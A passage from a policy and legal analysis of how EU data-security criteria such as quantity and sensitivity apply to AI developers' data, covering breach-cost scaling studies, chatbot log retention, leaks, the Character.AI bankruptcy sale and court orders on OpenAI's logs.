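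The thresholds still leave some patients less protected than others who have no more to lose. The clinic with 3,000 HIV results falls well below the limit for health data, so the rule would not stop it from sending all of them to a supplier in China. A hospital with 10,001 patients would have to meet CISA's requirements before sending their health data there.

A larger obstacle to using the rule as a model for AI security is that it governs transfers, not storage. A company could keep a million genomes on a badly protected server and have no duty under the rule, as long as it made no deal giving a listed country access. A regulator borrowing the sliding thresholds would need to apply them to the data a company holds. The rule also excludes lawfully public data, as *DOJ and CISA Issue New National Security Program to Regulate Foreign Access* describes, which would leave out much of a typical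 web crawl, whatever its size.

### The highest-factor rule

US federal agencies grade their own computer systems by potential harm rather than by number of records. NIST, the US standards agency, set out this method in the standards FIPS 199 (2004) and FIPS 200 (2006). Agencies estimate how bad the effects would be if each type of information in a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A "limited" adverse effect on the agency or on individuals counts as low, a "serious" one as moderate, and a "severe or catastrophic" one, such as loss of life, as high.

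The whole system then gets the highest of these grades. If *I*(*t*, *a*) is the grade for information type *t* and security aim *a*, the system's grade is the maximum of *I*(*t*, *a*) over every type and aim. NIST calls this highest-factor rule the high-water mark, and the grades are not averaged. The system's grade determines the starting set of security controls, which the agency selects from a NIST catalogue and adjusts to its circumstances.

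Suppose a police agency keeps its canteen menus, its staff's home addresses and its informants' names on one system. Exposing the informants could get somebody killed, so the system is graded high. An average over the three types of information might come out at moderate, and adding more menus would lower it further, which would weaken the protection of the addresses and names.

Under this rule, the agency has to protect its menus as carefully as its informants' names. It can avoid some of the expense by moving the names to a small separate system, which is often good security anyway. A worse way to save money is to persuade itself that the worst effect would be "serious" rather than "severe". NIST describes the grades in words, so two agencies may grade similar information differently, and an inspector has no number to check. The rule also puts a system with one high grade in the same category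 as a system with three.

The FIPS method is an incomplete substitute for the Court's three criteria. Its categories measure how bad the effects of a failure would be, while agencies consider the likelihood of an attack separately. Quantity matters only as far as it makes the effects worse. Still, this method works best for the clinic. An assessor who considered how exposure of an HIV result could harm a patient would probably grade confidentiality as at least moderate, and the small number of patients would be no reason to lower that grade.

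### When is splitting a database evasion?

Any rule with a threshold gives companies a reason to divide their data. If the threshold is two million people, a company with five million customers might create three regional databases and claim that none of them is large. But if the same administrator can log in to all three, an intruder who steals that administrator's password still gets all five million files. The CNIL's definition would probably prevent companies from avoiding the rule this way, because it covers the connected components and networks as well as the database itself.

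Suppose instead that each region has its own staff, encryption keys and network. A single theft would then expose only about a third of the customers, so the division would improve security, for much the same reason that the CJEU gave weight to watertight separation in 2024. A regulator could distinguish the two cases by counting the records an intruder could reach through one successful break-in, however the company defines a database. This count is harder to check than a customer total, and a company might honestly misjudge how separate its systems are, but it more directly reflects what a thief could take.

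### What the digital omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change several of these rules. The member states were expected to agree on a position in the Council of the EU in June 2026, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from a Czech industry association, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on one on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, and the present GDPR applies until they adopt one.

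The clearest change concerns breach reporting, already a graded duty under the GDPR. A company must document every breach, report it to the data protection authority unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and also tell the people affected if it is likely to put them at high risk. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the Council's position, companies would report to the authority only when a high risk is likely, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. This would remove the middle step, since the risk threshold for reporting to the authority would be the same as for telling the people affected.

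Hickman, a lawyer at White & Case (2026), thinks the extra day will make very little difference to most companies, because first reports are bound to be sketchy anyway. The higher threshold matters more. It would spare companies and authorities many trivial reports, but if a company wrongly decided that a leak was not very dangerous, the authority might never learn of it.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would still require companies to document every breach. It would also have the European Data Protection Board prepare common lists of circumstances in which a breach is, or is not, likely to create a high risk. If those lists included the number of people affected or the kinds of data, they could give companies something close to an official scale of harm.

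The Commission had proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but brought part of the idea back in a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names. KIberblick reports that such data would not be personal for an outside recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. They would become personal again if the recipient passed them to somebody who could. Processors would always be subject to the GDPR.

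If an AI developer buys pseudonymised hospital records for training and has no means of identifying the patients, Article 32 might not apply to its copy at all. The developer would then have no duty under Article 32 to secure the records, rather than a reduced one. Yet a thief might have other records that would identify the patients. The American rule is stricter here because it counts pseudonymised and encrypted data towards its thresholds.

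The Council seems to have left Article 32's balance of risk and cost largely unchanged. The June draft only explains that pseudonymisation is one possible security measure and is not required in every case. The October position adds a specific duty for AI. If health data or other sensitive data accidentally enter a training set, the developer must delete them once it finds them. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The duty has no minimum quantity, so it would apply even to a single patient's record.

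## Does the harm from a leak grow with the number of records?

Requiring more security from a company with two million customers than from one with two thousand assumes that bigger leaks do more harm. The Court of Justice did not examine that assumption when it made quantity a criterion in 2014. Researchers and insurers have collected the costs of thousands of ordinary data breaches, so we can check it, at least for harm to the companies that lose the data.

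### Four shapes of harm

Let *H*(*n*) be the harm from a leak of *n* records. Four simple forms of this function cover most of what a regulator needs to know. In the table below, a leak of 100 records always does 100 units of harm. For larger leaks, *H*(*n*) = 100 × (*n*/100)^*b*, where the exponent *b* determines how fast harm grows.

| Shape | *b* | 100 records | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
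| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Less than proportional | 0.5 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| More than proportional | 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Harm grows in proportion to the number of records if a thief steals €50 with each card number. It grows less than proportionally if the main cost is an investigation that takes about as long for 10,000 files as for 1,000. It grows more than proportionally if records reveal more together than separately, as location records often do. It doesn't grow at all if every record is a copy of the same server password, since a thief needs only one. A real leak can combine these patterns, and *b* may change as *n* grows.

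### What breaches cost companies

The best-known estimates come from the Ponemon Institute, which surveys companies about their breaches every year. In its 2013 and 2014 reports, it divided the total losses of the American companies in its sample by the number of records they had lost, which gave $188 and $201 per record. Multiplying such a figure by the size of a database assumes that *b* equals 1.

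Jay Jacobs tested that assumption on the institute's own data from 115 breaches in a December 2014 blog post for Data Driven Security, *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*. The flat cost per record explained about 13 percent of the variation in losses in one year and 2 percent in the other. Jacobs then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of records and losses. The line's slope, which estimates *b*, was 0.76 with a standard error of 0.07, so losses in these data probably grew more slowly than the number of records.

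With that slope, ten times the records means about 5.7 times the loss. The formula gives a loss of $2.3 million for 10,000 records and $13.4 million for 100,000, so the cost per record falls from about $234 to $134. The formula explained about half of the variation, much more than the flat cost did. But its predictions were off by $2.4 million on average, compared with $2.7 million for the flat cost, so it would not help much in predicting the cost of a particular breach.

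The Ponemon data left out breaches of more than about 100,000 records. Most later studies avoid this limit by using Advisen, a commercial database compiled from court cases, company filings and breach notices. Romanosky (2016) examined more than 12,000 events from Advisen and found that a typical one cost the company about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. *The True Cost of a Data Breach* (Jorion and Freund, 2023) reports that when Romanosky fitted a regression to 265 of these events, the number of records was the only significant factor among those tested, which included revenue, earlier breaches and whether anyone sued.

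Jorion and Freund fitted their own line to 1,101 breaches after 2012 with a known cost. The slope was only 0.32, so a breach with ten times as many records has roughly double the loss. The line explained 29 percent of the variation, and it was flatter for more recent years. Jacobs's formula explained just 13 percent of the variation in this larger set, so his steeper slope probably does not hold for very large breaches.

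The Cyentia Institute, a cyber-risk research firm, reached a similar result in *IRIS 2022* (2022). Its table of the probability of losses of various sizes for a given number of records implies a median loss of about $400,000 for 10,000 records and $6 million for 100 million. The median loss grows only about 16-fold when the number of records grows 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.3.

Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, found that a company's response costs grow faster with the number of records than the costs of the fines, court judgments and lawsuits that may follow. They started from 2,983 breaches of personal data. When the number of records rose by 10 percent, response costs rose by 5 percent, but fines and judgments rose by only 2 percent. At those rates, ten times the records would roughly triple response costs and increase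 fines and judgments by about 60 percent.

Theriot and Gowan report that Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, saw no distinct pattern linking losses to the number of affected records in the same database. But Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues included every kind of event, while Theriot and Gowan removed system outages and thefts of trade secrets. The number of records can hardly predict the cost of an event in which no records were taken.

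That problem has become more common with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until somebody pays. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses about 38,000 American cyber insurance claims on which insurers paid out or expected to. Of the four kinds of loss it compares, business interruption had the highest median, around $90,000. A factory that cannot operate for a week loses a week's production, regardless of how many customer files the attackers copied. This may be one reason Jorion and Freund's line became flatter.

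Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers events up to 2024, repeats, without publishing a new exponent, that larger breaches generally cost more but not in proportion to their size. The exponent for company losses therefore seems to be well below 1, and probably closer to 0.3 than to 0.76 once the largest breaches are included.

The exponent may be low partly because of which breaches get into the data. Jorion and Freund had cost figures for only 1.8 percent of the breaches with a known number of records. A small breach that costs nothing rarely leads to a lawsuit or an entry in a company's accounts, so the small breaches in these samples probably cost more than most small breaches. This would flatten the fitted line, so data on all breaches might give a higher exponent.

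### Cost per record and heavy tails

A single cost per record poorly predicts what a breach will cost, even among breaches of similar data. Theriot and Gowan describe two American health companies that paid settlements after exposing medical records. Quest Diagnostics exposed 34,000 records and paid $195,000, or about $6 per record. Aetna exposed only 12,000 but paid $19 million, or nearly $1,600 per record.

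IBM and Ponemon's annual survey, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, the breaches in the sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, so the average can't be used to estimate the cost of a 50-million-record leak. It is a poor guide even within that range. Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* tested the previous year's cost per record on breaches of the size the survey covers and found about a 74 percent chance that the estimate would be wrong by at least its full amount, and a 37 percent chance that it would be wrong by ten times that.

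The main reason is that breach losses have a heavy tail, meaning a few very large losses make up much of the total. Suppose 99 companies lose $100,000 each and one loses $100 million. The average loss is about $1.1 million, although no company lost close to that amount. The median, the loss in the middle of the list, is $100,000.

Real losses look much like this. For the decade to 2024, Cyentia's 2025 study gives a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million. Its 2022 report covered 1,893 events with a mean loss of just over $25 million, and the largest cost $12 billion. If that one event had happened a year outside the period, the mean would have been more than $6 million lower, a drop of about a quarter, even though ordinary breaches would have cost the same. Verizon deliberately leaves the average out of its study and reports that half of the claims exceeded $83,000 and the top 2.5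 percent exceeded $5 million.

A regulator worried about disasters needs to know the chance of an extreme loss, which rises with the number of records. In Cyentia's 2022 table, a breach of 10,000 records has a 1.8 percent chance of costing at least $100 million, and a breach of 100 million records has a 14.5 percent chance. But small breaches are far more common, so a rule that covered only very large databases could miss many of the disasters.

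### Why the victims' losses are different

All of these figures measure what a breach costs the company. The three criteria are meant to protect the people in the records, whose losses may grow differently with the number of records. Romanosky told Insurance Journal (2016) that a breach may be bad for the victim but "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company". Security economists point to this gap between the victims' losses and the company's, and Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, called it a market failure that governments need to address.

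The insurance data support this view. Lawsuits, regulatory penalties and similar liabilities appeared in only 6.4 percent of the claims in Verizon's study, with a median amount of about $22,000. The true share is probably higher, because lawsuits take years and some recent claims will grow. Still, most of the companies seem to have paid their customers little or nothing.

A company's cost per record falls in a large breach because some costs are spread over many records. The same investigators can examine one break-in whether it exposed 10,000 people or a million, and emailing each customer costs almost nothing. The harm to each victim does not fall in this way, since a patient whose diagnosis leaks is just as distressed when other people's diagnoses leak too.

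For some kinds of data, victims' total losses might grow more slowly than the number of records. A gang with 100 million card numbers, for example, may not have time to use them all before the banks cancel them. But none of the breach-cost studies measures this, so an exponent of 0.3 for company losses is no evidence that the millionth victim suffers less than the first. For many leaks of similar files, it is still more sensible to start by assuming that harm is proportional to the number of people affected.

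### When records reveal more together

Harm can grow faster than the number of records when several records concern the same person. *Unique in the Crowd* (De Montjoye et al., 2013) studied the mobile phone location records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out about 95 percent of them.

A simplified example shows why so few points are enough. Suppose a thief has the location records without names and knows that a certain woman was near the station at eight on Monday morning. If one person in 50 was there, 30,000 of the 1.5 million people fit. If each further point also fits one in 50 of those who remain, a second leaves 600 people and a third leaves 12. A fourth will probably leave only her, and the thief can then see everywhere else she went. In practice, later points can rule out fewer people, because those who pass the same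 station in the morning may also work in the same district.

In this example, the fourth point does far more harm than the first. A fifth would do little more to identify the person, although it might reveal a visit to a clinic. The harm to one person therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply, then less steeply again. After singling someone out, the thief must still connect the pattern to a name, perhaps through a home address or a dated holiday photograph.

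A regulator therefore needs to count people and records per person separately. If a leak contains *k* records on each of *m* people, the total harm is roughly *m* × *h*(*k*), where *h*(*k*) is the harm to one person. A million location points could be one point from each of a million phones, which would expose few people's habits, or a thousand points from each of a thousand phones, which would expose the daily lives of all the owners. A regulator who counted only records would treat these leaks as equal, and one who counted only people would consider the first far worse. The CJEU was concerned about this accumulation of records on one person when it warned of precise profiles.

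Until recently, combining records to identify people worked best with structured data, such as lists of places or film ratings. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to do this with ordinary writing. Starting only from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, their agent used full internet access to re-identify users of Hacker News, an online forum, and participants in Anthropic's interview project. The researchers say a dedicated human investigator would need hours to do the same.

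The researchers also built tests with known answers. One matched Hacker News accounts to profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. Another matched users across film discussion groups on Reddit, and a third split a single user's Reddit history into two periods and tried to match them. In the internet experiment, the agent's identifications were highly precise, meaning the names it proposed were usually right, but this doesn't show that it could name most users. People who mention their other accounts, as those in the LinkedIn test had done, may be easier to find than people who try to hide.

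The research measures identification, not the damage that follows, so it doesn't prove that harm to victims grows by any particular exponent. But it does make the steep part of the curve more important, because a program could make it worthwhile to try to identify each of 100,000 unknown people, whereas few thieves would pay an investigator to spend hours on each one. Identification also depends on what those people have written elsewhere. Ten anonymous messages that are harmless today may identify their author next year, after another site leaks, so the company holding them can't work out *H*(*n*) from its own database alone.

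### One key that opens everything

An administrator's password is a single record, but if it opens a database of five million customer files, the harm from its leak depends on those files and hardly at all on the size of the leak. The same is true of an encryption key. A thief who copies encrypted files gains almost nothing until obtaining the key, which makes all the files readable.

Such leaks are common in breaches. In Cyentia's 2025 study, intruders most often got in through valid accounts, for example with stolen passwords, throughout 2016–2024. They used such accounts in 43 to 60 percent of the incidents for which the researchers could identify a technique. A study of breach costs would normally count the customer files the intruder took afterwards, not the password, so it would record a large breach even though the first leak was very small.

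The number of records is also a poor measure of harm when the stolen thing is itself valuable. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20* (2020) includes a cryptocurrency theft that cost $50 million per record and a ransomware attack on databases that cost a tiny fraction of a cent per record, so an average of the two would not describe either.

The harm from a stolen key does not depend on the number of copies, but a company can reduce it by limiting what each key opens, requiring a second login factor, or cancelling the key quickly. It can also split an important key into five parts and require any three to use it, so a thief with two parts cannot open anything. A count of records would not reflect any of these measures. Unlike a key, a person's medical history cannot be cancelled after a leak.

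### What this means for a threshold

Whether dividing data reduces harm depends on how harm grows with the number of records. Suppose a company stores the 10,000 records in the table in ten separate databases of 1,000, and thieves eventually take all ten. If harm is proportional to the number of records, it comes to 10,000 units, the same as for a single leak. With an exponent of 0.5, the ten leaks do 3,160 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for the single one. With an exponent of 2, they do 100,000 units instead of a million, provided that nobody can combine the stolen databases.

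If harm grows in proportion to the number of records, a threshold based on that number is a reasonable way to decide which companies an authority should inspect first. The exact threshold will always be somewhat arbitrary, because the harm just above it is almost the same as the harm just below. If harm grows more slowly than the number of records, small leaks do more harm per record, so a threshold exempts a larger share of the harm than of the records. The authority would then need a decent minimum standard for everyone and should expect less from extra rules for the largest databases.

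Harm that grows faster than the number of records is the best reason for stricter rules above a threshold and for keeping databases separate. But the threshold should depend on how many records there are about each person and how easily someone could combine them with other data. A threshold of two million people would miss a company that had tracked 50,000 people for ten years.

When the harm from a leak does not grow with the number of records, a threshold above one record cannot address it. The regulator has to list these kinds of data and require protection from the first copy, as the American data rule does for certain government-related data. Passwords and encryption keys belong on that list, and model weights may too.

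## How well do the criteria fit interaction logs?

Interaction logs are the AI developer's data that most resemble the records the Court considered in 2014. They are about people, a few companies hold enormous numbers of them, and a company can usually match each one to an account and a time. They also contain what people wrote. The Data Retention Directive did not cover such content, and the Court treats access to it as more serious. In paragraph 39 of *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court held that the directive did not damage the essence of the right to privacy, because it gave the authorities no access to the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about data transfers to the United States, it held that a law giving public authorities general access to content does damage that essence.

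A law that made AI companies store everyone's conversations for the police would therefore be harder to defend than the directive was. Someone who asks a chatbot about a frightening symptom wants privacy for much the same reasons as someone who asks a doctor, even if a government could argue that typing to a chatbot is not communicating with another person.

### Quantity: people, messages and months

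More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. That is roughly 26 messages per person per week, or more than 1,300 a year.

How much of this a thief could find in storage depends on how long the company keeps it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives different periods for different customers:

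| Service | How long OpenAI keeps conversations |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrator chooses, then up to 30 days |
| API, the interface for other companies' software | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| API with zero data retention | Not at all |

OpenAI makes exceptions when the law requires it to keep data and, for consumer chats, when it needs to keep data for security. If a user never deletes a conversation, the policy sets no date for deleting it.

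Other companies chose different periods. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they let it train on them, and for 30 days, as before, if they didn't. That year, Google kept Gemini app chats for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. Someone who sends messages at a steady rate sends about 60 times as many in five years as in 30 days.

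Any threshold based on the number of people is far below a billion users, so regulators can distinguish between the largest providers better by how many months of logs they keep per person. A thief who takes 30 days of a user's chats may learn that the user is looking for a new job, while five years of chats may also reveal a divorce, two illnesses and a tax dispute. A regulator applying the quantity criterion to logs should therefore pay at least as much attention to the retention period as to the number of users.

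### Sensitivity, and what agents add

A few conversations could ruin someone's life if exposed, though most would embarrass nobody. A company cannot tell which are harmful without reading them or running a classifier on them. That hardly matters under the highest-factor rule, because a store of everything users type will certainly contain health data, confessions and secrets. The company should therefore grade the whole store by its most sensitive contents.

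Agent logs can contain material that no user typed. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to find out why a client's invoices don't match the payments. The agent searches a mailbox, opens bank statements and runs a script that prints a database password on the screen. If the provider logs every step, it holds the client's bank details, some of the firm's source code and a working password, and the client may not even know that the agent exists.

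Article 32 of the GDPR protects the personal data in this log but not source code that contains no personal data. The password is the most dangerous item, because a thief could use it to open a database much larger than the log. Engineers can reduce this risk by removing recognisable keys before saving the log and by giving agents passwords that expire within an hour. A program can spot a key with a standard format fairly easily, but it has more trouble with a password that a colleague mentioned in the middle of an email.

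### How chats have leaked

In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI. Users had pressed a "share" button, which put each conversation on a web page that search engines could find. Some pages contained medical questions, and at least one contained a password.

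An even larger exposure became public in early 2026. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the makers of Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to other companies' models, had set up its database wrongly. A researcher could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of whom had asked about suicide.

Getting any of this data took little skill. Two of the companies had left a database unsecured, and the third had published the chats through a feature that many users probably did not understand. These cases probably underrepresent thefts by skilled attackers, because researchers can find open databases by scanning the internet, while spies who copy logs keep it secret. The cases suggest that a small app can be riskier than a provider with 40 times as many users, so a regulator should not judge the likelihood of a leak by the quantity of data.

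### When the logs change owners

Unlawful access is also not the only risk to users, because a company can lawfully hand their conversations to strangers. Character.AI, whose users talked to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The data included IP addresses, sexual conversations, chats in which users told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, and risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged.

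The first known bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved its opening bid of $10 million on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. The backer turned out to be a New York investment firm. The attorneys general complained that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

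The same company won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform, including its brand and AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but the accounts of users under 18 will not move. This exclusion removes the worst part of the original plan, but it can protect only children whose age the company knows. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

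American bankruptcy law allows for an independent adviser, called a privacy ombudsman, when a bankrupt company sells user data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for one, but the judge only encouraged the company to consider it. European users may have more protection. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in *The New Distressed Asset* that a bankruptcy sale may not override duties under the GDPR.

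Better encryption would not have helped here, because the buyer gets the keys too. If Character.AI had deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have had far less to sell. A standard for logs therefore needs a rule on who may take them over, or at least a retention period short enough to limit how much a new owner receives.

### Logs that a court made OpenAI keep

Character.AI, like most AI companies, kept its logs by choice. The 2014 case is closer to what happened to OpenAI in 2025, when it had to keep data it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on millions of news articles without permission, and other publishers also sued. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how often the model reproduced their articles.

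On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the evidence in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order had no end date. OpenAI said that it did not affect Enterprise, Edu or zero-retention customers, so it applied to the logs of the general public.

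OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider. He refused in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using the model to infringe copyright. That is probably true of some users, but the order covered everyone who deleted a chat, including people who regretted discussing their marriage. In 2014 the Court of Justice raised much the same objection to a law that covered people with no link to any crime.

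The order is also weak on security by the standard of paragraph 66. It fills two pages, and its only instruction on how to store the data is the word "segregate". OpenAI decided the rest itself, putting the logs in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Those measures are sensible, but another company under the same order could have chosen worse ones. The Charter does not bind a court in New York. A judge can also supervise one company more closely than a legislature can supervise an industry, so an order may need less detail than a statute.

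The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The exception does not cover accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. Apart from those accounts, a user in Germany who deleted a chat in July 2025 can now expect it to be erased, but a user in the United States cannot.

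Whether OpenAI obeyed the order is in dispute. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in July, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected as evidence because the originals were gone. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately comment.

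### Six months under the AI Act

EU legislators created their own retention duty in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the business using the system to keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Data Retention Directive also set a six-month minimum.

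These requirements do not apply yet because the European Union postponed the high-risk rules when the technical standards were late. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, dates the amending regulation to 8 July 2026.

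The log-keeping articles as adopted in 2024 do not, on their face, satisfy paragraph 66. They set a minimum retention period but no security rules for the logs, let alone rules adapted to how many there are, what they contain or who might want them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate cybersecurity, but it mainly addresses attackers who want to change how a system behaves. To protect the confidentiality of personal data in the logs, a company must rely on Article 32 of the GDPR, which is worded generally and allows cost to be taken into account. The Data Retention Directive relied on older rules of the same kind, and the Court found them insufficient.

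The Court might still uphold the logging duty. The Act covers particular systems rather than nearly everyone's communications, and it requires a record of events, which need not include every word. A log for a hiring tool might show when it ran, which version ran and what score it gave. Logs are meant to show why a system went wrong, and a rejected applicant may need one to prove discrimination. These differences make the interference with privacy less serious, so the Court would probably accept less specific rules. Legislators could still easily remove the doubt, for instance by having the overdue standards state how companies must encrypt, separate and destroy such logs.

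These articles require logs but contain little about securing them. They also mostly don't apply to ordinary chatbots, whose logs are the largest and most intimate collections.

### Separating, redacting and deleting

A chatbot company could adopt the watertight separation from the telephone cases by keeping names, IP addresses and conversations in separate stores. It could also remove the link between each person's conversations, so that someone who stole them all would find separate texts rather than a record of each user's life. This may help more than separating the stores, since much of the harm comes from having many of one person's conversations together.

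But storing identity data separately does not protect users who identify themselves in their conversations. If a user writes "I'm Anna Keller, I teach at the primary school in Brill, and I've just been diagnosed with epilepsy", the conversation store alone contains her identity and her illness. In 2024, the CJEU allowed general retention of IP addresses only if the storage arrangements ruled out precise conclusions about a person's private life. A store of conversations could never meet that condition, however well the company separated it from other data. According to the CJEU's summary, even Advocate General Szpunar's more permissive proposal covers only traffic and location data.

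The company would have to remove the identifying words from the text. OpenAI's lawsuit tested this on a very large scale. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then settled for 20 million. OpenAI objected to handing over even those, but Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. In a letter to her quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI replied that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale". Wang refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

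OpenAI used an AI tool to remove personal details and delivered the sample in December 2025. According to the publishers' motion, the tool had made over 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Wang called this "frankly mindboggling". Wang told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less, and it produced a new version a week later. The publishers complained that this version still hid their own names and web addresses, which they wanted to search for.

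Lighter redaction leaves more details that can identify people. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes one conversation from a set of 93,000 that Washington Post reporters examined. The user had asked ChatGPT to draft a police complaint and included so much family detail that removing the account name would hardly have hidden the user's identity. Language models can now identify people from such details cheaply. If 20 million conversations each contain ten identifying details, a filter that catches 99.9 percent of them still misses 200,000.

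Redaction is therefore best used as a backup to other safeguards. The court did not rely on it alone. A confidentiality order also covers the sample, and OpenAI says its access controls prevent the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant material. These additional safeguards matter more as the number of logs grows. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, again without users' identities.

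For many purposes, nobody needs to see individual conversations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers described a system called Clio, in which a language model summarises each conversation without private details, a program groups similar summaries, and the system discards groups with too few users. Staff see only a description of each remaining group, such as "help with debugging code", and its size. The company can learn what people use its model for and then delete the conversations, although they can still be stolen before it deletes them.

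Only deletion protects a conversation from all later theft, and it must include the backups. A company can do this by encrypting each user's chats with a separate key and destroying the key on request, which makes every copy it holds unreadable at once. Destroying the key does not affect copies that have already left the company.

### Do safety teams need long retention?

Short retention seriously limits investigations of misuse. Someone planning an attack may spread their questions over many months, and a criminal group may use hundreds of accounts that look harmless individually. If the company deletes all logs after 30 days, investigators who discover a new method of abuse in October cannot find out who used it in March.

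A company can meet much of this need by keeping only suspicious conversations for longer. If Anthropic's safety filters flagged a conversation, its policy in 2025 allowed it to keep the conversation for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. A provider that receives 18 billion messages a week would hold about 1.9 trillion if it kept them all for two years. If it kept everything for 30 days and one message in a thousand for two years, it would hold about 79 billion, or 4 percent as many.

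The remaining objection, which Charleton and O'Connor raised about the Omagh telephones, is that nobody can pick out the important records in advance. A filter will miss abuse it was not built to recognise, and those logs will have been deleted by the time somebody knows what to look for. That may justify keeping some unflagged data longer, such as account and payment details that link one offender's accounts, without keeping the text of everyone's conversations. A company that wants to keep the text as well should have to show that investigations have failed for lack of it.

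The smaller store also needs stronger protection than the larger one. It holds flagged conversations, including those about suicide, abuse and crime, and some from novelists, nurses and frightened parents who were flagged by mistake. A thief who took only the smaller store would get a tiny share of all messages, but these would include a large share of the most damaging ones, already sorted. Character.AI's risk scores were part of the sale because they showed which users to look at, which is also why they were useful to its safety staff.

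## How well do they fit training data, including what a model memorises?

The largest collections of training data are often the least secret. Common Crawl's August archive has about 430,000 times as many items as a set of 5,000 medical notes that a developer licensed from a hospital, but stealing the notes could do far more harm.

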